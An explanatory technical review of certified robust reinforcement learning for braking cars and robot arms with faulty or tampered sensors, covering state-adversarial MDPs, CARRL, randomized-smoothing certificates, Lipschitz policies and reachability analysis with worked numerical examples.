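# Certified robust reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles and industrial robots with unreliable sensors

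## Reinforcement learning when the sensors are wrong

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward after each one, and adjusting itself to increase the total reward. Researchers have used it to control cars, robot arms and other machines that must act on sensor readings several times a second. Those readings are sometimes wrong, and a controller that performs well on correct readings can act badly on slightly incorrect ones. Certified robust reinforcement learning aims to prove a limit on the harm that a defined set of wrong readings can do. Much of the work so far concerns video games and small simulated control tasks, so the main open question is how much of such a guarantee holds in a real vehicle or factory.

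### A car that learns to brake

In *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to brake for a pedestrian who might step into the road. The car's initial speed is between 10 and 60 km/h. The *state* is the true situation, here the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car. The *observation* is what the sensors measure of that state. Every tenth of a second, a *policy*, the rule that turns an observation into an action, chooses one of four *actions*: hold the current speed, or slow down at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s².

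The *reward* here consists of two penalties. Braking costs more the farther away the pedestrian is, which discourages stopping much too early, and a collision costs an amount that grows with the square of the car's speed. A poor balance between the two produces a car that is either too cautious or reckless. From these rewards a neural network learns to estimate the *Q-value* of each action, meaning the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

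q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

E is the average over everything that might happen next, and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The network produces four Q-values, one per braking strength, and the policy chooses the braking strength with the highest Q-value.

Chae and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs at each level of urgency, and the car hit the pedestrian only when even full braking would have come too late. It usually stopped about 5 m short, which is about 2 m more than the 3 m distance below which they count a collision. Their simulation added slight noise to the pedestrian's position. A sensor that overstated the distance by more than 2 m throughout the approach could make the car stop within 3 m of the pedestrian, even if the policy and brakes worked correctly.

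Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the field commonly assumes that the observation reveals the state exactly, and uses the same letter for both. The resulting model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The assumption gets harder to defend as observations include more numbers. Chae's network takes in 15 numbers, while the emergency-braking controller in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) uses a greyscale dashboard image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers, any of which can be wrong.

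### Wrong readings as distinct from wrong physics

A trained policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to its sensors. The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses the sim-to-real gap, which is the difference between a simulator and the physical machine. It groups defences by whether the unexpected change is in the dynamics (the rules governing how the machine moves), outside forces, the action or the observation.

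On a wet road, the strongest brake setting no longer produces a deceleration of 9.8 m/s², so the policy was trained on the wrong dynamics. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats problems of this type, including one in which an opponent changes the rule for the next state after seeing the controller's action, while the controller still knows the true state. Worn brakes that deliver less braking than the policy requested are an actuator fault, which *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) models as a disturbance of limited size added to the action. When the sensor readings are wrong, the road and the brakes may still behave as expected, so a guarantee against wrong readings does not cover ice or worn brakes.

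### Where wrong readings come from

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) lists sensor noise, environmental uncertainty and external interference as causes of wrong sensor readings. Miscalibration should be listed separately because its errors persist. The examples below are illustrative.

| Cause | On a vehicle | In a factory |
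|---|---|---|
| Noise | The measured distance to a pedestrian jitters from one reading to the next | A joint sensor on a robot arm jitters around the true angle |
| Weather or glare | Low sun washes out the camera image | Light off a polished part hides its edge from the camera |
| Miscalibration | A knock turns the radar by one degree, which displaces a car 50 m ahead by about 0.9 m | A technician refits a camera slightly askew, and every part appears a few millimetres to the left |
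| Tampering | A transmitter broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals | An intruder on the plant network changes readings on their way to the controller |

These errors behave differently over time, and experiments tend to represent some better than others. Random noise is the easiest to imitate. *3D RL-DWA* (2026) tested a robot navigation method by adding random errors of about 5, 10 and 20% of the average laser-measured distance. Independent errors like these partly cancel over many readings. Weather does not change from one reading to the next, so *Perturbation-mitigated USV Navigation with Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of an uncrewed boat, assumes one consistent noise pattern for a whole run. A knocked radar is wrong in the same direction until somebody fixes it, so averaging does not help. A person who tampers with a sensor can time the errors to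 do the most harm.

Several sensors can also fail together. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) corrupts up to five sensors at once in CARLA, a driving simulator, but always leaves at least one intact, whereas heavy fog might degrade all of them.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Most proofs in the field start from a model that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced under the name state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds one ingredient to the ordinary MDP, an adversary that stands between the world and the policy. Each step runs as follows:

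1. The world is in state s.
2. The adversary picks a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s).
3. The policy receives ŝ and chooses an action a.
4. The world moves on from the true state s under action a, and pays out the reward for what really happened.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. The error need not come from an attacker. The adversary represents the worst case, so a bound that holds against it also holds for errors caused by noise, glare or a bent sensor bracket, as long as those errors stay inside B(s). Models that assign a fixed probability to each wrong reading cannot provide such a bound, because they describe typical errors rather than the worst ones.

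The outcome then depends on B(s), the *perturbation set*. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), most related work uses an L∞ ball of radius ε, which means that no number in the observation may be off by more than ε. In their video-game tests, Zhang and colleagues set ε to 1/255 of the brightness range, one step on the usual 256-level scale. This set includes faint noise across the picture, but glare that turns part of the image white is far outside it.

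The L2 norm instead takes the square root of the sum of squared errors. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) applies it to a whole run, so the adversary has one error budget to spread over all the steps. Such a budget suits brief errors better than lasting ones, because a constant offset b over T steps uses up b√T. In a four-second approach with 40 readings, a budget just large enough for a single 1 m error allows a constant offset of only about 16 cm.

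### Why one error affects every later step

An image classifier that mislabels one picture starts afresh with the next. A controller does not, because its action changes the state from which it must continue. For a fixed policy π, Zhang and colleagues express the value of a state under the worst adversary through the value of the states that follow it:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

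Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward. The false observation ŝ affects only the policy's choice of action. The reward and the next state depend on that action and the true state s, and V(s′) accounts for the effects on every later step.

The braking car, for example, needs about 14 m to stop from 60 km/h under full braking. Suppose the pedestrian is 20 m away and a false reading keeps the car at constant speed for half a second. The car covers 8.3 m in that time, which leaves 11.7 m. Even if every later reading is correct and the car brakes fully, it hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. A single bad reading could conceivably cause this delay, because the network's input holds the last five positions and a false one stays there for five decisions.

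Timing matters for the same reason. Kumar and colleagues give the example of the video game Pong, where a wrong move matters far more when the ball is close to the paddle. An adversary that watches the game can save its budget for those moments.

### Whether a best policy exists

In an ordinary MDP, a single policy is always best from every state, and it needs neither memory nor randomness. Zhang and colleagues proved that this fails when an adversary controls the observations. Their counterexample has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move on". The agent earns 1 point for moving on from S1 or staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. The adversary may present any state as any other.

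| Policy | Value from S1 | Value from S2 | Value from S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for correct readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy that earns 100 from every state on correct readings falls to 0, because the adversary can make it take the wrong action every time. The coin-toss policy ignores the observation, so false readings cannot lower its score. No policy is best in all three columns. To earn 100 from S2 and S3, a policy must stay whatever it observes, because if it had any chance of moving on when shown S1, the adversary would show it S1. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from S1, where the coin toss earns more.

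Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could avoid the problem. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026) used the same example in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* to show that memory can help, but that even among policies with memory there may be none that is best from every starting state. For finite problems, an optimal policy does exist once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed. Their algorithm approximates this policy, and they tested it on problems up to the video game Freeway over a horizon of 12 steps. Fixing these probabilities seems reasonable for a robot arm that begins each cycle from the same position, but it is a stronger assumption for a car.

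Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a more optimistic answer in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*. If the adversary can only present states that have the same best action as the true state, then an optimal policy exists and is the same as the optimal policy without an adversary. They argue that the excluded states are very rare in complex tasks. This is plausible for faint pixel noise but less convincing for the braking car. A 2 m error can easily put the measured and true distances on opposite sides of the point where braking becomes necessary, and the states near that point matter most.

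Zhang and colleagues also give an upper bound on how much reward a given policy can lose to false readings. The loss is at most αD, where D is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false reading can cause, and α is 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest reward. In the three-state example, α is about 19,800 and no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is informative only if false readings shift the action probabilities by less than about half a percent. The bound is mainly useful in training, where it justifies penalizing policies whose output changes sharply within B(s).

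### Certificates and attack tests

A *certificate* is a proved statement about behaviour for every observation in the perturbation set, or one that holds with a stated probability. *Empirical robustness* is good performance under the perturbations that somebody tried, and it may not extend to others. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested a conventionally trained policy on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The policy's average score was 3,081 on correct readings and 2,923 under random errors, so a team that tried only random noise would have thought it robust. Under the most damaging of five deliberate attacks, with the same limit on error size, it scored 79.

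Training against a worst-case adversary raised the lowest score to 1,001 but cut the score on correct readings by 32%. For HalfCheetah, another simulated robot, it cut the score on correct readings by 72%. The same paper attributes these drops to training that gets stuck on mediocre solutions, not to an inherent conflict between robustness and performance on correct readings.

Certificates do not depend on which attacks the testers thought of. For a policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value, the simplest certificate is a proof that the policy picks the same action for every ŝ in B(s). Zhang and colleagues trained two Pong policies that both kept the perfect score of 21 under attack. They could prove that the action would not change in every frame of the test games for one policy, but in no frame for the other. The uncertified policy may be just as safe, but its score alone cannot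 establish that.

Even the complete certificate covers only the games played, since a new random start leads to frames that nobody has checked. Gaps in the certificate can also multiply the cases that a proof about total reward has to cover. If two actions remain possible at each of 20 steps, the proof has to follow about a million sequences of actions, unless it bounds the total directly, as Kumar and colleagues do.

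### Three meanings of "certified"

In most of the machine-learning literature, "certified" means that something has been proved about the network or the policy, and the proof may cover only a narrow claim. Kumar and colleagues point out that an earlier method for Q-value networks essentially guarantees only that the network's own estimate is stable. A stable estimate can still be wrong about how dangerous a situation is. Kumar and colleagues' bound covers the reward actually earned, but only in the environment used for the test runs, which in their experiments was a game or a simple simulation.

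Control engineers more often use "certified" to mean that something has been proved about a model of the machine. For example, they might prove that a car with given equations of motion and a given sensor error never enters a forbidden region. Such a proof covers the whole cycle of sensing, deciding and moving, but it applies to the physical car only to the extent that the equations and the assumed sensor error are accurate.

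Manufacturers and regulators call a product certified when an authority or an accredited body has approved it. The approval may rest on track tests, documents and audits of the development process, without any theorem about a neural network. Even with a valid mathematical certificate for errors of up to 10 cm, a braking policy would need this approval before a car could use it on a public road.

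## Proofs about a single decision and about total reward

When a proof that the policy's action stays the same throughout the perturbation set fails, the machine still has to act, and the failure does not show which action would be safest. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) proposed a method for choosing one, called CARRL (Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning). CARRL leaves a trained Q-value network as it is and changes only the rule that picks the action.

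### Choosing the action with the best worst case

A controller that receives the reading ŝ does not know the true state s. If the error is at most ε, however, s must lie within ε of ŝ. Each action then has a lowest Q-value over all the states that fit the reading, and the robust choice is the action for which this lowest value is highest:

a* = argmax over a of [ min over s in B(ŝ) of Q(s, a) ]

The limit ε can differ from one input to the next, which matters for a robot arm whose observation mixes angles, speeds and torques.

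The exact minimum is hard to find because of the network's rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so a network with many ReLUs is a patchwork of a huge number of linear pieces. The exact problem is NP-complete, which makes it too slow for a robot that decides several times a second. Everett and colleagues therefore compute a guaranteed lower bound for each action:

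1. Take the interval from ŝ − ε to ŝ + ε for every input.
2. Pass the intervals through the network layer by layer. This gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u on what can enter each ReLU.
3. If l is positive, the ReLU passes its input on unchanged. If u is negative, it outputs 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the ReLU is undecided, and two parallel lines enclose its output: uz/(u − l) from below and u(z − l)/(u − l) from above.
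4. Replace each undecided ReLU by its lower line if a larger output would raise the Q-value, and by its upper line if a larger output would reduce it. The network turns into one linear function, A·s + c, which never exceeds the true Q-value anywhere in the interval.
5. Subtract from its value at ŝ the most that the permitted errors can take away:

Q_l(ŝ, a) = A·ŝ + c − Σᵢ εᵢ|Aᵢ|

CARRL picks the action with the highest Q_l. The last step needs no search, so the controller can repeat the calculation for every new reading.

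As an example, suppose a braking controller receives a single number, the distance d to a pedestrian in tens of metres, and its network has learned these Q-values:

Q(keep) = ReLU(2d − 3)

Q(brake) = 0.6 + 0.1d

The sensor reports d = 2. If that reading is exact, keeping the current speed is worth 1 and braking is worth 0.8, so the ordinary policy does not brake. If the reading may be off by 0.5, the true distance is between 1.5 and 2.5, and the input to the ReLU is between 0 and 2. Keeping the current speed could then be worth as little as 0, while braking is worth at least 0.75, so CARRL brakes.

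With ε = 1, the distance is between 1 and 3, so the input to the ReLU is between −1 and 3. The ReLU is now undecided because its input can be negative or positive. The slope of its lower line is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the lower bound for keeping speed is 0.75(2d − 3), which falls to −0.75 at d = 1. The true minimum is 0, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
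|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for "keep" | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
| True minimum for "keep" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower bound for "brake" | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Choice | keep | brake | brake |

The gap between −0.75 and 0 does no harm here, but in other cases it could make CARRL choose the worse action. If the Q-value of braking were −0.4 + 0.1d, it would stay between −0.3 and −0.1 over the same distances. Keeping speed would then have the higher Q-value at every possible distance, but CARRL would still brake because −0.3 is higher than −0.75. A flat lower line at 0 would fix this in this one-unit network, but in a large network no single choice of line is best for every ReLU.

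Everett and colleagues prove that the rule with exact minima cannot make this mistake. CARRL shares that guarantee only if its bounds rank the actions in the same order as the exact minima, which is certain when no ReLU is undecided. A less reliable sensor requires wider intervals, which leave more ReLUs undecided and so weaken the guarantee.

CARRL also reports how much its choice might cost. If Q_u is an upper bound, computed in the same way with the lines exchanged, then the loss compared with the best action for the true state satisfies

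Q(s, best action) − Q(s, CARRL's action) ≤ max over a of Q_u(ŝ, a) − Q_l(ŝ, CARRL's action)

For ε = 0.5, keeping speed is worth at most 2 and braking is worth at least 0.75, so braking gives up at most 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. The real maximum is 1.15, at d = 2.5. The certificate is a little higher because it compares the best case for keeping speed with the worst case for braking, which occur at different distances. The controller can compute the right-hand side from the false reading, without knowing s.

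### What a bound on the Q-value leaves out

All these bounds apply only to the network's own estimate, a limitation that Kumar and colleagues pointed out in an earlier version of CARRL. Everett and colleagues assume that training has produced the correct Q-values. If the network wrongly assigns a value of 0.9 to maintaining speed near a pedestrian, perhaps because training seldom included that situation, CARRL will certify a value close to 0.9, regardless of the real chance of a collision.

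If the Q-values were perfect, adding up the losses at each step would give a valid bound on the total loss, but the guarantee would still weaken over a run. In the example, 40 steps at 1.25 each allow a loss of 50 before discounting, while the Q-values are around 1.

Choosing ε is also difficult because sensor noise often follows a normal distribution, which has no largest possible error. Everett and colleagues suggest setting ε to twice the standard deviation in the sensor's datasheet, so that the interval contains the true value about 95% of the time. But that figure applies to a single reading. If the errors are independent, the chance that 100 successive readings all fall inside the interval is below 1%. Covering all 100 with 95% probability requires an ε of about 3.5 standard deviations, which makes the bounds looser and the controller more cautious.

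The certificate does not cover a step where the reading falls outside the interval, although the machine will not necessarily fail there. A lasting error larger than ε, such as one from a radar knocked out of alignment, voids the certificate at every step and cannot be predicted from the datasheet.

### Smoothing a single decision

Everett and colleagues developed CARRL mainly for observations made up of only a few numbers, such as those of a simulated robot among pedestrians. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) consider it suitable only for such low-dimensional tasks. Their paper, *CROP*, instead uses randomized smoothing, which needs no access to the network's weights and also works on images. The controller makes many copies of the observation, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the network on each copy and averages the Q-values for each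 action. It then takes the action with the highest average.

This averaging limits the effect of a false reading. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2 m and the sensor overstates a distance by 0.5 m. The noisy copies of the true and false distances are then distributed very similarly, so the network's average responses to them must be close, even if it responds erratically to individual copies.

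Wu and colleagues turn this into a certified radius for one action:

r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

Here q₁ and q₂ are the averaged Q-values of the best and second-best actions, rescaled so that the network's lowest possible output is 0 and its highest is 1. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Any error with an L2 size of up to r leaves the action unchanged. Because distance is the same in both directions, the controller can compute r at the false reading ŝ, and a true state s within r of ŝ would have led to the same action.

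The rescaling is a weak point because nobody knows the full range of a network's outputs. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, give an example with σ = 0.1, 100 noisy copies and average Q-values of 3 and −3. If the outputs range from −10 to 10, the radius is 0.007. If they range from −3.5 to 3.5, it is 0.086, about 12 times as large. Wu and colleagues estimate the range from a sample of states and clip every output to it, which keeps the radius valid for a controller that acts on the clipped values. Sun and colleagues object that the certified radius would be too large if the true range were wider than the estimate, which is correct for a controller that uses the raw outputs.

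Sun and colleagues avoid the problem by using the share of noisy copies for which each action is best. These shares replace q₁ and q₂ and always lie between 0 and 1. If braking is best for 90% of the copies and keeping speed is best for 10%, the radius for σ = 0.1 is 0.13.

More noise does not always enlarge the radius. The factor σ grows, but heavy noise also hides differences between situations, which brings the averages of the top two actions closer together. In tests by Wu and colleagues, policies for the video game Freeway tolerated a σ of up to 1.0, while a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all policies for Pong. The radius in Pong also rose and fell periodically during play.

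No method can make the radius large at every step. A braking policy has to switch from keeping speed to braking at some distance, and close to that distance a tiny error changes the action. At 60 km/h, a car that takes ten readings a second covers 1.67 m between them. On every approach, at least one reading therefore falls within about 0.83 m of the switching distance, and an error of that size can change the action. The harm is usually slight, since the car only starts to brake one step early or late, but a proof that relies on every action staying the same still fails.

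Steering angles and joint torques vary continuously, so there is no second-best action to compare with the best one. Sun and colleagues instead use the median of the outputs for the noisy copies and prove a limit on how far a false reading can move it. If the error is half of σ, the steering angle under the false reading lies between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the angles that noisy copies of the true observation would produce. Their proof does not establish that this interval is narrow enough to keep the car in its lane.

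### From single actions to total reward

If the error at every step is smaller than the smallest radius in a run, no action changes, and in an environment without randomness the reward stays the same too. For larger errors, Wu and colleagues work out which actions become possible at each step, follow every resulting sequence of events and take the lowest total reward as the bound. They discard sequences that cannot affect the bound and store results that recur, but the number of sequences still grows quickly. In Pong, the method gave a bound above zero only for small σ and small errors. It also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and repeat it exactly, which is impossible on a real road.

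Kumar and colleagues bound the total directly and allow individual actions to change. Their smoothed policy adds noise to each new observation once and acts on the result, without averaging. Suppose it reaches a given score in a share p of runs without false readings. Against any adversary whose errors over the whole run have an L2 size of at most B, the chance of reaching that score is at least

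Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

With σ = 0.2 and a success rate of 90%, a budget of B = 0.2 shifts the normal curve by one standard deviation, which gives a certified success rate of 61%. The formula has no terms for the network, the physics or the rules of the task because the test runs already include their effects.

Smoothing proofs for image classifiers compare two normal distributions of equal width, one centered on the true image and one on the false image. In a control task, the noise at one step influences the action, which the adversary can observe before choosing the next false reading. Later errors then depend on earlier noise, and the combined distribution is no longer normal. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an adversary still cannot push the success rate below the bound given by a simple worst case, in which the entire budget B goes into the first number of the first observation. The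 proof therefore only needs to compare two normal distributions a distance B apart.

Applying the formula to several score thresholds gives a bound on average reward. Suppose a policy scores 0, 50 or 100 points in each run, with at least 50 in 90% of runs and 100 in 60%. Its average is 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.6 = 75. For B = σ, the two percentages fall to 61% and 23%, so the certified average is about 42. Wu and colleagues apply the same formula to percentiles. For B = σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the reward without an attack. The risk-sensitive certificates of Li, Panda and Xiang also cover measures other than the average.

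Testers have to estimate p from runs. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each certificate. At this sample size, the general inequality they use for score distributions lowers an observed success rate by 1.4 percentage points, which reduces the certified rate from 61% to 58%. With 100 runs, the deduction is 13.6 points and the certified rate is 39%. Doing 10,000 runs is easy in a simulator, but on a test track, 10,000 four-second braking manoeuvres would take 11 hours of driving, not counting the return to the start each time.

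A success rate of 90% is also far too low for a car. Suppose instead that all 10,000 test approaches end without a collision. The collision rate on correct readings is then below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. If false readings can cause a shift of one standard deviation (B = σ), the formula guarantees only that the collision rate stays below 0.75%, or about one approach in 130, which is 25 times the limit for correct readings.

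### Why the certificate shrinks on longer runs

The budget B covers the whole run, so the total amount a lasting error uses grows with every step, in proportion to √T. The table shows the effect of a constant shift of 0.02, with σ = 0.2 and a success rate of 90% without errors.

| Steps | Budget used | Certified success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 83% |
| 40 | 0.13 | 74% |
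| 100 | 0.20 | 61% |
| 300 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 3% |

At ten decisions a second, 1,000 steps are less than two minutes of driving. Raising σ to 0.63 would make the certificate for 1,000 steps as good as the one for 100, but only if the policy kept its 90% success rate with more than three times as much noise.

Kumar and colleagues met this limit in Pong. In a version that ends after the first goal, typically after about 100 steps, the smoothed policy's certified score was higher than an undefended policy's score under attack. In the full game, which lasts until one side has scored 21 goals, the certificate was useless. They explain that the bound also covers environments where one false reading spoils all later rewards. Each rally in Pong is almost a fresh start, so a single error can lose little more than one goal, but the formula does not account for this.

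Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the success rate under attack equals their bound, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming something about the environment. Such an assumption is sometimes reasonable. If a robot arm returns to the same starting position after every 40-step cycle, a certificate for one cycle applies to every cycle, and the 74% in the table holds for each of them. A car on a long journey has no comparable reset.

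The budget also adds up over the numbers within one observation. Shifting 15 inputs by the same amount uses √15, or almost four, times as much of the budget as shifting one. The effect is much larger for images. The Atari games in these studies use greyscale pictures of 84 by 84 pixels. If every pixel in a single frame changes by one brightness level out of 256, a person can't see the difference, but the change has an L2 size of √7,056 = 84 levels. Smoothing certificates therefore suit errors concentrated in a few numbers better than errors spread over many pixels, such as haze, glare or a change in exposure, which they cover poorly.

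In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) sought better bounds from the same kind of test runs. Their method finds the lowest average reward that could result if false readings changed the distribution of runs by up to a certain statistical distance. This is a convex optimization problem, so standard software can find the true minimum. On Freeway, its bounds were higher than those of Kumar and colleagues, although the advantage shrank as σ grew. Since the earlier bound is already the best possible for the chance of reaching a given score, the gain presumably comes from using the sampled scores more efficiently, which would not remove the effect of run length.

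Mu and colleagues also certify limits on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute errors, by changing the measure of statistical distance. This adds less than it may seem to, because an error's L2 norm is never larger than its L1 norm, so a certificate for an L2 budget already covers every error within the same L1 budget. They also certify rewards when an attacker replaces a limited number of actions, but this requires the policy to deliberately take the worst action with some probability, which would be hard to justify in a car.

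### Training for larger certificates

A small change in an ordinary network's input can change its output sharply, and then no proof method will find a large radius. One remedy, used in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024), is a Lipschitz network, in which no output can change by more than the largest change in any input. Each unit adds an adjustable offset to each of its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and forms a weighted sum. The weights are positive and add up to no more than 1, so no unit can amplify an error.

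The certificate then requires only the difference between the two highest action scores. An error of ε can lower the best action's score by at most ε and raise the second-best action's score by at most ε, so the action stays the same as long as ε is below half the difference. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.18, the certified radius is 0.06. For a distance scaled so that 1 stands for 50 m, this radius corresponds to an error of 3 m.

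This certificate needs no random noise or repeated runs. It uses the L∞ norm, so it covers errors in every pixel at once, and it does not shrink with the length of the run. However, it has to succeed at every step, and it cannot do so near the switching distance.

Training such a network directly is difficult because the average output of each layer drifts as the policy changes. Nie and colleagues first train an ordinary network as a teacher and record its actions on correct readings. They then train the Lipschitz network to imitate those actions, with an additional term that rewards a wide difference between the network's top two scores. Giving this term more weight relative to imitation enlarges the radius but preserves less of the performance on correct readings.

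Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, apply a similar idea to smoothed policies. Their method, Certified-rAdius-Maximizing Policy (CAMP), adds a penalty during training whenever the best action's Q-value under noise is not far enough above the second-best. On its own, this penalty leads the network to exaggerate its Q-values and makes training unstable, so they train a second network in the usual way and have the first imitate its choices. They compute the certificate after training, using 10,000 test runs and the bound of Kumar and colleagues, so it is valid even if the reasoning behind the penalty is only approximate.

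CAMP's largest gain was in Cartpole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. At one noise level, CAMP doubled the certified reward compared with training on noisy observations alone. The gains in the Atari games were smaller. Training with CAMP took about twice as long in most tasks, for example 28 hours instead of 13 on one graphics processor for Pong.

CAMP is still far from what a camera-driven machine would need, as two results from Wang and colleagues show. In Pong, the improvement was clearest for budgets between about 11 and 64 brightness levels over the whole game, but changing every pixel of a single frame by one level already uses 84. In 10,000 runs of Cartpole, the smallest difference between the top two Q-values was 0 for conventional training and at most 0.0002 for CAMP. The two actions are therefore still practically tied in some states, as one would expect of any policy that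 has to switch between them.

Smoothing can also greatly reduce performance when every reading is correct. Sun and colleagues measured this on three Atari games, scaling the scores so that a conventional network without noise gets 1.

| Network | Score without smoothing | Smoothed at test time only | Smoothed, with a trained denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 1.000 | 0.424 | 0.989 |
| Trained for robustness (RadialDQN) | 0.926 | 0.310 | 0.929 |

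The denoiser is a second network, trained to reconstruct the original picture from the noisy one before it reaches the Q-value network. It counts as part of the policy, so the smoothing proofs still apply. The middle column is somewhat unfair to Kumar and colleagues, who also trained their policies with noise. Even so, most of the loss appears avoidable. For two simulated walking robots, Sun and colleagues smoothed the policy from the start of training, and it scored 0.929 on correct readings, compared with 0.870 for a conventional policy.

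Their policies also did better under attack, a measure of empirical robustness. When an attacker could change every pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range, the robust network in the table scored 0.210 on its own and 0.735 with smoothing and the denoiser. On an 84 by 84 picture, such a change has an L2 size of up to 4.2 on a scale where full brightness is 1. That is roughly ten times the largest budgets at which Wang and colleagues saw clear gains in any Atari game.

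Tests of smoothed policies can also overstate robustness if the attack ignores the smoothing noise. A standard attack reduced the reward of one of Sun and colleagues' policies by 24% on average, while a version that accounted for the noise reduced it by 62%. In Freeway, the score fell from 34 to 32 under the standard attack and to 6.6 under the adapted one. Kumar and colleagues had earlier found their smoothed policies far more robust in tests than their certificates guaranteed, and could not tell whether the certificates were too pessimistic or the attacks too weak. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that weak attacks account for at least part of the difference.

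## Proofs about a vehicle or robot moving in a modelled environment

The smoothing bound of Kumar and colleagues doesn't use a model of the machine's physics, so it has to allow for environments in which one bad reading ruins everything after it. *Closed-loop verification* uses the machine's equations of motion and a model of its sensors to calculate a *reachable set* for each moment, which contains every state the modelled machine could be in at that time. If none of these sets touches a forbidden region, the modelled machine stays safe whichever of the considered starting states it begins in.

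### One step of the calculation

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, analysed a braking policy for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle in the CARLA driving simulator. Every tenth of a second, the policy receives a camera picture and sets a brake command u between 0 and 1. The distance d and the speed v then change as follows, until the car stops:

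d′ = d − 0.1v

v′ = v − 0.1(ku + a₀)

Here k is the strength of the brakes and a₀ is the deceleration without braking. One step of the proof goes like this, with an invented range for u:

1. Choose the start set. In this case d is between 6 and 8 m, v between 6 and 6.4 m/s, k between 8 and 10, and a₀ between 0.3 and 0.55.
2. Use the sensor model to enclose every observation that these states could produce.
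3. Pass this set of observations through the policy network, using linear bounds like those in CARRL, to get a range of actions. Suppose u comes out between 0.2 and 0.5.
4. Put the ranges into the equations of motion. The new distance is between 5.36 and 7.40 m, and the new speed is between 5.45 and 6.21 m/s.
5. Compare this reachable set with the unsafe region, d < 0. They do not overlap, so no collision is possible at this step.
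6. Start again from the new set.

Geng, Li and colleagues continue for 20 steps and also require the car to finish within 3.5 m of the other vehicle. An overlap in step 5 would not prove that the car can crash, because the calculated set also contains states that no car could reach.

### How the sets grow

In the example, the range of speeds has nearly doubled in width, from 0.4 to 0.77 m/s. The new set includes a state the car cannot reach, in which it is 5.36 m away and moving at 5.45 m/s. Only a car that started at 6.4 m/s can be that close, and even the hardest braking would leave it at 5.85 m/s. The next step starts from the whole set, including the unreachable states, so the excess compounds.

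The overestimate is largest when the calculation doesn't keep each action paired with its state. Suppose a car is up to 1 m to either side of its lane centre. At each step, it moves back by half its measured offset, and the measurement may be wrong by up to 0.1 m. A calculation that keeps the offset and correction linked halves the offset and adds 0.05 m, so the car ends the step at most 0.55 m from the centre. If the calculation treats them as two separate ranges, it has to add the largest offset to the largest correction in the same direction, which gives 1.55 m.

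| Step | Largest offset, linked | Largest offset, separate ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 0.55 m | 1.55 m |
| 2 | 0.33 m | 2.38 m |
| 3 | 0.21 m | 3.61 m |
| 4 | 0.16 m | 5.47 m |

The right-hand column shows a car leaving the road when it would actually stay on it, because the calculation allows a car on the left to receive the correction meant for a car on the right. To reduce this error, verification tools describe actions as functions of the state where possible. They also divide the set of starting states into small cells, which gives tighter ranges but multiplies the amount of computation.

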